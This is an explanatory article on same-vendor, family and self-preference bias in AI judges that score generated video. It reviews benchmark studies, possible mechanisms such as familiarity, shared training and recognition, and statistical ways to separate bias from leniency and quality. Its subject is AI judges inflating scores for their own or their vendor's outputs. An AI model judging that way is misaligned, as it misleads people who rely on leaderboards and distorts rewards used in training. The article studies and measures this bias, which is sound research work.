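# Same-vendor bias in vision-language model judges used to score generated video

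## How models score generated video, and what it means for judge and system to share a vendor

A vision-language model (VLM) judge is an AI model that takes written instructions and a video, or still frames sampled from it, and returns a score, a pass/fail verdict or a choice between two videos. Researchers who build benchmarks for generated video use these judges instead of human raters or alongside them. Several companies that make capable judges also make video generators, so a Google model can end up scoring Google's own entry in a benchmark. If the judge scores that entry higher than it would score an equally good video from another vendor, the difference is same-vendor bias.

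### One judging run

A scoring run starts with a text prompt and the video generated from it. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of automatic video scoring, gives the judge eight evenly spaced still frames from the video, including the first and last. For a five-second clip of 120 frames, that is every seventeenth frame, or about one every 0.7 seconds. It shrinks each frame to at most 448 pixels on its longer side and attaches the frame's timestamp. The instructions tell the judge to check whether the requested objects are there, whether the named action happens, and whether any required position or order holds. A video that looks drawn loses no points for its style unless the prompt asks for realism.

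The judge returns a score, and a fixed rule converts it to accept or reject. One video for the prompt "sword fighting" scored 48 and was rejected, although people had verified that it met the request. The judge reported no visible contact between the blades, but the contact may have fallen between two sampled frames. The number of frames the judge gets matters more than overall accuracy suggests. The judge agreed with people on 91.1% of videos when given only the middle frame and on 92.7% when given eight frames. But on ten test pairs in which one video ran the event or the camera movement backwards, it got no pairs right with the single frame and all ten right with eight.

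Other judges take the whole video file as input. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 judges from eight model families and included only models that accept video directly. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were not among them. *Code2Video-Compass* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) had to send both of these families frame sequences because their programming interfaces did not accept video files. Judges from different vendors may therefore receive different input for the same clip.

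Some judges also receive the sound. *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on clips from the video generators Sora 2, made by OpenAI, and Veo 3, made by Google. The judge received nine instructions, one for each quality to be scored, each with its own 1–5 rubric and only the inputs it needed. For a prompt about a girl working at a computer in a Scandinavian bedroom, the judge compared the room, the plants and the desk with the text, checked that the typing sounds fitted the picture, and gave its score with a written explanation. Its scores followed human ratings well on questions of meaning, but less well on picture quality and the timing of sound, where a judge that samples few frames misses fast changes.

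The judge's output takes one of three forms. A 1–5 score is the most common for overall quality. A checklist splits the prompt into pass/fail questions. Chen and colleagues use up to 16 questions per video and report the share passed, then add 1–5 scores for coherence, visual design, motion and engagement. In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two videos for the same prompt and picks the better one.

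A judge panel is a group of judges that score the same videos independently, usually so that the benchmark can average their scores. A panel member can consist of more than one model. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three members, one of which sends questions about the picture to one model and questions about the sound to another.

### Why benchmarks use model judges

Human ratings are the reference standard for scoring generated video, but they are slow to collect. Liang and colleagues ran 300 prompts through two generators, which produced 600 clips. Rating each clip on nine qualities requires 5,400 scores, even if only one person rates each clip. They relied on six doctoral students for the ratings, and a new generator would require another round.

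Older automatic metrics cost little to run but measure narrow things. Fréchet Video Distance, for instance, compares the statistics of a batch of generated videos with those of real ones, without using the prompt. VBench, a widely used suite of metrics, includes an action score that depends on whether a recognition model finds the named action in the frames. Zhu and colleagues show that this score can be wrong. For the prompt "baby waking up", an animated baby that wakes and stretches scored zero, while a photorealistic baby that stays asleep scored one.

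The main comparison covers 360 videos for 120 prompts. Three annotators watched each video in full and marked whether it followed the prompt completely, which gave 359 usable labels. VBench's metrics matched 71.6% of those labels, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched 92.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 93.9%.

The gap is real but flatters the judges. Most of the videos did complete the request, so a rule that accepts everything would agree with people in 88.6% of cases. Zhu and colleagues also picked half of the prompts because VBench had accepted one video and rejected another, so the 71.6% describes that mixture and not VBench in general. The separate error rates are more informative:

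| Scorer | Completed code-made videos rejected | Failed pixel-generated videos accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VBench metrics | 26.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 43.8% |

The two VLM judges hardly ever turn down good work. They still pass about two failed clips in five.

The two judges also make different mistakes. In 50 further pairs, Zhu and colleagues edited a finished video to remove one required behaviour, for example by redirecting a moving object so that it never touched its target. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the edited video below the original in all 50 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 46. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was therefore worse at noticing a removed event, even though it agreed with people more often. Two judges can score a video differently for reasons unrelated to who made it.

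### Pixel generators and code-made video

Benchmarks now score two kinds of video, and the possible ties between judge and maker differ.

Pixel generators such as Veo, Sora, Wan and Seedance produce frames directly from a prompt. They normally cannot act as judges because they return only video, not a verdict. When Gemini scores a Veo clip, the judge and the generator are separate models from the same company. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes a single model that accepts video and outputs both video and text, so in principle it could generate a clip and then score it. None of the benchmarks above uses it as a judge.

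To produce code-made video, a language model writes a program that a browser or graphics engine renders. In CodingVBench, the programs are web pages that produce five-second animations. Chen and colleagues ask for complete videos, often more than a minute long, with text, charts and several scenes. The same general model can both make and judge code-made video without special design, because writing code and assessing frames are both ordinary uses of such a model. GPT-6.1 Sol does both in CodingVBench, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash does both in Code2Video-Compass.

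A finding about one kind of video therefore does not carry over to the other. If a judge favours animations it programmed itself, that is no evidence about how it treats photorealistic clips from a separate product of the same company.

Benchmarks sometimes use one judge to score both pixel generators and code-writing models. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash score ByteDance's pixel generator Seedance 2.5 and 18 code-writing models on 60 tasks. Seedance scored 3.217 for overall quality, slightly above the code-writing models' average of 3.149. Seedance is a neutral system in that comparison, meaning that its vendor made none of the judges.

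### Which vendors make both

The table lists companies with both a model that can read and assess video and a pixel generator.

| Vendor | Model that can judge | Pixel generator | State of the generator, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Veo 3.1, Gemini Omni | Available |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sora 2 | Withdrawn |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Wan | Open model, first described in 2025 |
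| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Lite | Seedance 2.5 | Tested in a 2026 benchmark |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | MiniMax-H3 | Tested in a 2026 benchmark |

Google has the strongest position in both judging and generating video. Google Cloud lists its Veo 3.1 video model as generally available, with retirement no earlier than May 4, 2027. Google also has the Omni line, which combines Gemini with the company's generative media models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). The newest version, which Nangia (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, generates clips of up to 15 seconds.

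The OpenAI pairing, a GPT judge scoring Sora video, is for now mostly historical. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the closing date for the Sora app and website, and September 24 for the API. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company had dropped both the model and the app but planned to bring Sora back. A GPT judge can still score clips that researchers collected earlier, such as Liang and colleagues' Sora 2 set.

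MiniMax is easy to overlook because benchmark builders have tested its general models but haven't used them as judges. Chen and colleagues sent those models whole video files, so the models can at least take the input a judge needs.

Other vendors are known for only a judge model or only a pixel generator. Anthropic's Claude and Xiaomi's MiMo have both served as judges, but neither company has a widely used pixel generator. A Claude judge can show same-vendor bias towards video made with code written by Claude, but there is no widely used pixel generator from Anthropic for it to favour. Runway is known for its pixel generators and not for a general vision-language model.

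### Leniency, same-vendor bias, family bias and self-preference

Suppose a video deserves 3.0 on a 1–5 scale and a judge gives it 3.4. If the judge scores every system's videos 0.4 higher than other judges do, the extra 0.4 is leniency. Leniency raises every score on a leaderboard but doesn't change the ranking, as long as the same judge scores every system.

The same judge then gives 3.7 to another video worth 3.0, this one from a system made by the judge's own vendor. Leniency accounts for 0.4 of the extra 0.7 points, and the remaining 0.3 is same-vendor bias. The term applies whenever one company made both the judge and the video system, as when Google's Gemini scores a clip from Google's Veo.

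Family bias is the same surplus when the judge and the maker belong to one line of models, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash scores a video that Gemini 4 Argon programmed. If the judge gave 3.8 to a video worth 3.0, the score would include 0.4 of family bias. Self-preference is the narrowest case, in which a model judges its own output. If Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 3.9 to its own animation worth 3.0, the score would include 0.5 of self-preference. The surplus grows with the closeness of the tie in these made-up figures, but it may not in practice. Establishing the 3.0 is the harder problem, because nobody observes what a video deserves and every estimate of bias has to use a substitute.

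CodingVBench contains a small real case. Both of its judges scored code-made videos from two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, between 114 and 120 videos each:

| Maker of the video | Passed by GPT-6.1 Sol | Passed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.5% | 99.2% |

The Claude judge passed slightly more of the OpenAI models' videos than OpenAI's own judge did, including those GPT-6.1 Sol made itself. If anything, this is the reverse of same-vendor bias. But the gaps are only one or two videos per model, and pass rates are so close to 100% that a judge favouring its own vendor could barely raise them.

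The same data show a large gap between vendors that company ties can't explain, because VBench's metrics rest on recognition models that neither company made. On the 120 shared prompts, people found 95.8% of GPT-6 Astra's videos complete and 96.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's. VBench's metrics accepted 87.5% of Astra's videos and 59.2% of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 drew more simply, with bare geometric shapes in 46.7% of its videos compared with 29.2% of Astra's, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in style. A judge that gave higher scores to elaborate drawing would also favour Astra, whichever company built the judge.

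### What depends on the scores

Leaderboard positions often depend on small margins. In Code2Video-Compass, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 18 models, including itself and Gemini 4 Argon. Averaged over the four 1–5 marks, Gemini 4 Argon has 3.50 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.42. Gemini 3.8 Flash has 3.24, just ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 3.20. If same-vendor bias had added a tenth of a point to the Google models' averages, removing it would reverse the order of both pairs. The benchmark's overall ranking is less exposed to such bias because it averages ranks over 15 measures, only five of which come from the judge. Chen and colleagues also compared the judge's quality marks with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.783. The agreement is good, but a correlation across many systems can stay high even if one vendor's entries all get a small bonus.

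Judges' scores are also used in training. Cao and colleagues list rewards and data filtering among their uses. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores a generator's clips, and training makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scored well. As a filter, the judge decides which clips stay in the training set for a later model. Inflated scores can therefore change the system itself as well as mislead people who read a leaderboard.

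How closely such a reward follows human opinion depends on what the judge has to assess. Cao and colleagues asked their 16 judges to rate the physical plausibility of generated clips, using four fixed categories of physics. The judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.239 on average and 0.346 at best. With categories fitted to each judge, the average rose to 0.315. Human ratings don't explain most of the variation in these scores, so a preference for the look of one vendor's videos could account for some of it without being noticed.

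## How a shared vendor could raise a score

A shared vendor can raise a score only if something links the judge to the video. The video may be familiar to the judge, or the company may have used the judge to train the generator. Both models may have been trained on the same clips. The video may carry signs of which company's model made it, or a model from one company may have several roles in the same benchmark. Each link would produce a different pattern of scores and needs its own test. Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of models that judge text and code.

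### Familiarity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing likely tokens. A judge that scores predictable text higher will therefore overrate its own output, even if it cannot identify the source.

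Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that nearly all the judges they tested rated lower-perplexity responses more highly, and that a judge's own responses tended to have lower perplexity for that judge. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that the text summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower average perplexity than those expert raters gave top marks. The perplexities came from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, so perplexity measured with one model can help explain another model's marks.

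Familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often a judge passed work that had failed an automated check. They divided the judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To control for familiarity, they compared only outputs with similar perplexity for the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It was 0.94 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, which gives no sign of self-preference.

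Nobody can run the same check on a Gemini judge and a Veo clip. The judge takes in frames and returns text, so it produces probabilities for the words of its verdict but not for the pixels. The generator might supply an estimate of how likely the clip was, but that would measure how typical the clip is of Veo, not how familiar it is to Gemini. A researcher could also compute the perplexity of the judge's description of the clip, but an unusual clip can have an ordinary description.

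Video rendered from code is a partial exception. The program is text, so its perplexity can be measured for any judge whose token probabilities are available. But the judge normally sees the rendered frames, not the code, so familiar code can raise the score only if the model's coding habits show on screen, for example in its layouts or colours. If familiarity raises scores, videos from low-perplexity programs should score higher than other videos that people rate as equally good.

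For pixel generators, researchers can test only indirectly whether a judge favors its own vendor's clips because their look is familiar. They can change a clip's look while keeping its content, and see whether the extra score changes with the look. If familiarity is the cause, similar-looking clips from other companies should also score higher. If only the vendor's own clips do, familiarity is a poor explanation.

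### Training overlap

A company building a video generator can use its own vision-language model to caption the training clips, rewrite users' prompts, select the data or score the output as a reward model. Any of these uses can pass the model's mistakes on to the generator.

Suppose the captioner calls every forward movement of the camera a "zoom". A generator trained on those captions learns to move the camera forward when a prompt asks for a zoom. A judge from the same model line makes the same mistake, so it passes a clip that a careful human rater would fail, and the generator's score is biased upward. If the captioner instead labels camera movements correctly, the generator follows prompts better and deserves its higher score.

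The makers of two video generators have documented such links, Alibaba in *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) and ByteDance in *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

| Job | Wan | Seedance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning training clips | A model built on Alibaba's Qwen | A model trained from Tarsier2 |
| Rewriting users' prompts | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus | A model trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B |
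| Selecting clips for visual quality | A purpose-trained scoring model | A specialised visual quality model |

Wan-Bench, the Wan Team's own benchmark, does part of its scoring with Qwen2-VL, which checks object counts and positions, physical plausibility, smoothness and artistic style. A different Qwen-based model described Wan's training clips, and a third Qwen model rewrote the prompts. This arrangement makes same-vendor bias possible but doesn't show that it occurred.

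Qwen2.5-Plus adds considerable detail to users' prompts to match the captions used to train Wan. One user asked only for a camera following a motorboat that chases dolphins. The rewritten prompt adds a documentary style, a driver with a life jacket and helmet, a bright blue sky and a few white clouds. If a Qwen judge gives higher scores for the same kind of detail, Wan's clips may benefit even when the user never asked for it.

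Seedance has the more direct link, because it was trained using reward models. Gao and colleagues trained three, for basic quality, motion and aesthetics. The basic-quality model, which scores how well the picture matches the text and whether shapes hold together, is a vision-language model that they don't name. They adjusted the generator to maximise the combined reward, and alternated between improving the generator and improving the reward models. If the unnamed model is closely related to a ByteDance judge, this training has pushed Seedance towards that judge's criteria. The reward models learned from human preference labels, which should limit the problem but doesn't remove it, because training also reinforces whatever the reward models wrongly score highly.

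A judge and a video generator can have linked training even when they come from different companies. Seedance is a ByteDance product, but its prompt rewriter started as an Alibaba model, which links it to a Qwen judge, also from Alibaba. Sorting by company would classify this pair as unrelated, and using it as the unbiased comparison could hide part of the same-vendor bias.

Both reports describe 2025 versions, and later versions may work differently. Neither report is evidence of how Google trained Veo or OpenAI trained Sora.

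The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a generator, one with captions and rewards from the judge's company and one with those from another company. Few people outside the vendors could afford that, but Wan is an open model, so anyone can replace Qwen2.5-Plus with another company's rewriter and generate the clips again. Qwen judges, other judges and people could then score both sets. If the Qwen judges' surplus shrinks with the new rewriter, the original rewriting contributed to it. If the surplus stays the same, the captions may still be responsible.

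### Shared training data

A company may also train its judge and generator on the same licensed film, or include the generator's clips in the judge's training data. The judge could then treat the generator's usual flaws, such as slightly melting hands, as normal and miss them when scoring.

A shared vendor could also lower a score. Gao and colleagues included clips from different stages of their own generator in the data for Seedance's reward models, and people had marked the best and worst clips on each quality. A model trained on such labels has been given examples of its vendor's failures, labeled as failures, and may detect them more readily than an outside judge would. The direction of the bias depends on what the judge learned about the clips from the labels, so it can't be determined just from knowing that the clips were in the data.

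Vendors may also keep generated material out of their training data. The Wan Team trained a classifier to remove generated images from Wan's training data, because even a share below 10% could noticeably harm the results. This doesn't show whether Alibaba also filtered the data used to train its judges.

An experiment on text shows that training models on the same data can reduce self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge picked its own answer over a rival's, then subtracted how often a group of three other models picked that same answer. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, the difference was 2.1 percentage points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. It was 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen in the versions that the two companies had tuned on different data.

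The shared data plausibly made the two models write more alike, which weakened each judge's preference for its own answers. In video, the same process could extend a judge's preference to all systems trained on similar clips. These are most likely to be models from one company, but they could also come from two companies that use the same public footage. Some neutral systems would then receive the surplus too, and a comparison with them would understate it.

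Only the vendor can check directly whether particular clips were in a judge's training data, but outsiders can compare dates. A judge whose training data ended in January can't have been trained on clips from a generator released in June. If it favours that generator as much as an earlier version, training on the new generator's clips isn't the cause. Training on the earlier version's clips could still raise the new generator's scores if the two versions produce similar flaws.

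### Recognition

Benchmarks usually hide the names of the systems from the judge, but the video may still reveal them. The simplest clue is a visible logo in a corner. A system's typical colour palette, camera movement or way of drawing may also identify it. An invisible watermark, a pattern made for detection software, would matter only if the judge had learned to respond to it.

Recognition raises a score only if a clue to the video's maker survives the preparation of the video, the judge connects the clue with the maker, and that connection changes the score. CodingVBench, for example, shrinks frames to 448 pixels on the longer side, which may make a clue such as a small logo unreadable.

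Pombal and colleagues tested the other two conditions on text and code. They asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own, then grouped the judges' own outputs by their answers. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't, meaning they judged their own unrecognised code more harshly than code by unrelated models. On IFEval the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference well within the uncertainty.

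The LiveCodeBench gap is large, but it doesn't prove that recognition caused the higher marks. A judge may guess that code is its own because the code looks right to it, and pass the code for the same reason. To test whether recognition raises marks, an experiment has to change the clue about who made the content and leave the content itself unchanged.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competitors' answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's surplus fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 with an "attractive" style, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a humorous one. Style accounted for much of the preference, though not all of it. The drop is also compatible with familiarity, because the rewriting may have made the judge's own answers less predictable to it as well as harder to recognise.

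Recognizing a video as its own vendor's could also lead a judge to score it lower. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, define self-preference bias to include a judge systematically marking down its own outputs. A company that trains its models to avoid self-promotion might produce such a judge.

To test whether recognizing a video's maker raises its score, researchers could put one company's visible watermark on another company's clip and score the clip with and without it. If a Gemini judge gives the same clip more points when it carries a Google mark, recognition has raised the score. House style is harder to test this way because changing it also changes how good the video looks. In CodingVBench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 drew with bare geometric shapes far more often than GPT-6 Astra did. For style, researchers could first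 ask the judge to name each video's maker. If it does no better than chance, recognition can't explain much of any difference in scores.

### One model in several jobs

A benchmark can link a judge and a generator even if they otherwise have nothing in common. One company's model may write the prompts or the scoring rubric, or help produce the videos it later scores.

*CollabVR* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually well-documented case. It describes a system that helps video generators with visual reasoning tasks, such as sorting objects by size. At each step, a vision-language model, by default Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans one action. The generator makes a short clip of that action, and the same model accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model's suggested repair goes into the next prompt. Each task allows up to three steps, with up to three attempts at each.

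Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge on Gen-ViRe, one of the two benchmarks, which has 72 tasks. As the critic, Gemini removes the failures it detects but misses others. In a comparison with human annotators, it accepted 43 of 125 clips that people had rejected. As the judge, the same model will probably miss those failures too and rate the finished video as cleaner than a person would, which could inflate the score.

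Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 score the same videos. A version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 that other researchers had trained for reasoning tasks generated all of them. In the Pass@2 and Pass@4 methods, Gemini picks the best of two or four videos. In VideoTPO, Gemini critiques whole videos and rewrites the prompts.

| Method | Gemini's part in making the video | Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score from GPT-5 |
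|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | None | 0.391 | 0.345 |
| Pass@2 | Picks one of two | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Pass@4 | Picks one of four | 0.438 | 0.403 |
| VideoTPO | Criticises and rewrites | 0.488 | 0.435 |
| CollabVR | Plans, checks and repairs | 0.531 | 0.477 |

GPT-5 gave lower scores than Gemini throughout but ranked the five methods in the same order. CollabVR's margin over VideoTPO was 0.043 with Gemini as judge and 0.042 with GPT-5, but this is a weak test because both methods used Gemini. Pass@1 is a better baseline because it used no vision-language model. CollabVR's gain over Pass@1 was 0.140 with Gemini as judge and 0.132 with GPT-5. Against Pass@2 and Pass@4, the gain was larger with GPT-5 as judge. If Gemini favors videos it helped to make, the effect is too small to see here.

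The check is limited because GPT-5 scored each video only once, from eight frames, while the Gemini scores average three runs. GPT-5 may also overlook some of the same failures as Gemini, and the check would not reveal those. In the text experiments by Pombal and colleagues, judges from five model families tended to pass the same failed answers more often than chance would explain.

Other evidence suggests that most of CollabVR's gain is real. The second benchmark, VBVR-Bench, uses fixed rules instead of a model judge to compare videos with reference solutions. CollabVR raised the score on it from 0.671 to 0.757. VideoTPO, which had beaten Pass@1 under both judges on Gen-ViRe, scored slightly below Pass@1 on VBVR-Bench, at 0.650. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so this result doesn't prove that the judges overrated VideoTPO.

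Kim and colleagues also changed the helper and kept Gemini as the judge. CollabVR scored 0.541 with GPT-5 as helper and 0.510 with Qwen3.5-27B, against 0.531 with Gemini. They conclude that the Gemini judge does not favour videos made with Gemini's help. The result gives some support to this, but changing the helper also changes the quality of the help. If GPT-5 plans better than Gemini, that advantage could hide any extra credit the judge gives to videos made with Gemini's help. Separating the two effects would require GPT-5 to score the videos it helped make as well, and they report no such scores.

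Neither check covers Google's own generator, Veo 3.1. Gemini scored it 0.481 alone and 0.550 with CollabVR, but GPT-5 scored none of its videos. The study therefore tests whether Gemini favours videos it helped to make, but not whether it favours videos from Google.

Reference answers can create a similar link. *UniVBench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 videos that covers captioning, generation and editing. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference captions, and three people checked and corrected each one. In the captioning task, the judge compares every model's caption with this reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 54.1%, and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 came second with 42.8%. Gemini may well be the better captioner, but its captions were also compared with references that began as its own drafts. Scoring the captions again with references written from scratch by people,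 or drafted by another company's model, would show how much of the lead depends on that.

### Does a different architecture rule out the bias?

*UniVBench* argues in its supplementary material that self-preference is not a concern for its scores. According to the paper, self-preference arises when a language model evaluates its own output and can recognise it. UniVBench uses vision-language models to evaluate the output of video generators, and the paper argues that the usual cause is missing because the two differ greatly in architecture and training data.

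This benchmark's judge, Seed 1.6, is made by ByteDance, which also makes the top-scoring model in text-to-video generation. That model, Seedance-1.0-Pro, scored 77.9%, ahead of Wan2.2-14B with 74.9%.

For text-to-video, the argument holds against self-preference in the narrow sense, because Seedance can't score its own clips and Seed 1.6 didn't make them. It also weakens the case for familiarity, because Seed 1.6 doesn't generate pixels and so has no output habits that could make Seedance's pixels predictable to it. The argument fails for captioning, another UniVBench task, where Seed 1.6 is both the judge and one of the models being scored. Seed 1.6 scored Gemini's captions well above its own, so any self-preference wasn't strong enough to change the winner.

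Same-vendor bias is broader than self-preference, and most of its possible causes don't require the judge and generator to share an architecture. A vision-language model can influence a generator of any design through captions (as with Wan's captioner), rewritten prompts, or rewards (as with Seedance's reward model). A judge can see a logo or a house style however the generator works. A benchmark's prompts could also suit one company's generator, whatever the judge's architecture. UniVBench's text-to-video prompts are captions that Gemini drafted, which might suit a generator trained on Gemini's captions. No Google generator took part in that task, so this advantage couldn't affect the ranking.

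The claim about training data would address the concern about shared clips if there were evidence for it, but *UniVBench* does not compare the training data of Seed 1.6 and Seedance. Two models can also have very different training sets overall and still share the clips that matter.

Seedance's lead may be deserved, and none of this shows that Seed 1.6 favoured it. Seedance scored 12.2 points higher than Wan on action but 14.5 points lower on backgrounds. Wei and colleagues also compared their scoring system with human experts on a tenth of the data and found nearly 85% agreement. That doesn't rule out a small bias towards one company, and Seedance's overall lead is only three points. To test for bias directly, people and a judge model from a company with no link to either generator could score the same Seedance and Wan videos.

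## How vendor bias is separated from strictness and from quality

A benchmark with several judges produces a table of average scores, with a row for each judge and a column for each video system. In an own-vendor cell, such as Gemini's average score for Veo, the judge and the system come from the same company. A high score there may mean that the judge favours Google, that it is lenient with every system, or that Veo's videos are better. Researchers separate these explanations by estimating leniency and quality from the rest of the table and subtracting both from the cell's score.

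### Splitting a score into four parts

The standard tool is the additive model, which treats each cell as a sum:

score(j, s) = μ + a(j) + b(s) + γ(j, s)

Here j is the judge, s is the system and μ is the average of the whole table. Leniency a(j) is the judge's row average minus μ, so it is negative for a strict judge. Quality b(s), or more exactly quality as this panel scores it, is the system's column average minus μ. The interaction γ(j, s) is whatever remains:

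γ(j, s) = score(j, s) − row average − column average + μ

The formula adds μ back because subtracting both averages removes it twice. Same-vendor bias makes γ positive in the own-vendor cells.

Suppose three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, score Veo, Sora and Wan from 1 to 5, and each adds 0.3 points to its own vendor's videos. Google's judge is otherwise 0.3 points stricter than OpenAI's, and Alibaba's is 0.3 points more lenient. Veo's videos are half a point better than Sora's, and Wan's are half a point worse. These made-up figures give the following table:

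| Judge | Veo | Sora | Wan | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Alibaba | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Column average | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Google's and Alibaba's judges both add 0.3 points to the score of their own vendor's system, but comparing scores within a row doesn't show this, because it mixes bias with differences in quality between systems. Google's judge gives Veo a score of 3.5 and the other two systems an average of 2.45, so it seems to favour Veo by 1.05 points. Alibaba's judge gives Wan 0.45 points less than it gives the others, so it seems biased against its own vendor.

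Comparing different judges' raw scores for the same video generator mixes vendor bias with differences in leniency. Google's judge gives Veo 3.50, which is 0.15 below the other two judges' average of 3.65, so it seems to mark Veo down. By the same comparison, Alibaba's judge seems to give Wan a bonus of 0.75.

The interaction avoids both errors. For Google's judge and Veo it is 3.5 − 2.8 − 3.6 + 3.1 = 0.2, and it is also 0.2 in the other two own-vendor cells. This is less than the 0.3 bonus because each bonus also raises the judge's row average and the system's column average, so the subtraction removes part of it. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) recovers the average bonus in a table with n judges and one own-vendor system for each, which here gives 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.3.

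The correction gives the exact average bonus but not the exact bonus for each judge. If only Google's judge favored its own vendor, by 0.3 points, the same calculation would estimate a bonus of 0.2 for Google and 0.05 each for OpenAI and Alibaba. One judge's bias distorts the estimates for the others more when there are fewer judges. With only two judges, the table can't show which of them is biased.

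Besides vendor bias, the interaction can include a judge's preference for a visual style that its vendor's system happens to produce. Random variation between videos also adds to it.

### The row-wise error in a study of text judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of comparison matters. Four families of open-weight language models, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5, each answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge assessed its own output, so the study measures family bias rather than self-preference.

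A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A judge's support for an answer is its average score over both orders. The two families' scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5. No judge can score all four above 0.5, so the leniency term drops out of the model.

The row-wise comparison takes a judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other three:

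row-wise lift = 4/3 × (b + γ)

The factor is 4/3 because the four quality terms sum to zero. If a family's own term is b, the other three average −b/3, and the difference is b + b/3 = 4b/3. The same holds for γ. Quality therefore remains in the result, and a strong family will look biased even if its judge is fair.

The column-wise comparison instead keeps the answers' family fixed and changes the judge. It takes the support a family gets from its own judge and subtracts the average support it gets from the other three:

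column-wise lift = 4/3 × γ

The two comparisons give very different pictures of the same data. In this table, support is a percentage and lifts are in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row-wise lift | Column-wise lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 6 | 3.4 |
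| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 0 | 7.6 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair when their lifts are calculated by row, but their lifts are equal when calculated by column. The apparent difference arises only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability from the pattern of wins. Across the four families, ability has a correlation of 0.95 with the row-wise lift and −0.24 with the column-wise lift.

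When the data were shuffled to break any link between a judge and its own family, the row-wise lift should have averaged zero. Instead it averaged +8.4 points for Qwen and −8.0 for Yi, so a researcher using this measure would find vendor bias in data that contain none.

The average lift over all four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It stayed positive in a second run with smaller judges at higher numerical precision, which gave 6.6 points, and in all 72 variations of the analysis. Its size is less certain, because estimates ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across those variations, and removing the Qwen judge cut the lift to 3.7.

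The order of the answers also affects the estimate. When the order changed, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first but also hides any family preference in those pairs. The lift was 21.1 points in the pairs with consistent verdicts, but that isn't a better estimate because the steadier judges, such as Qwen, contribute more of those pairs.

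A lift of this size can change results. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates reached a different outcome than a panel that balanced all four families.

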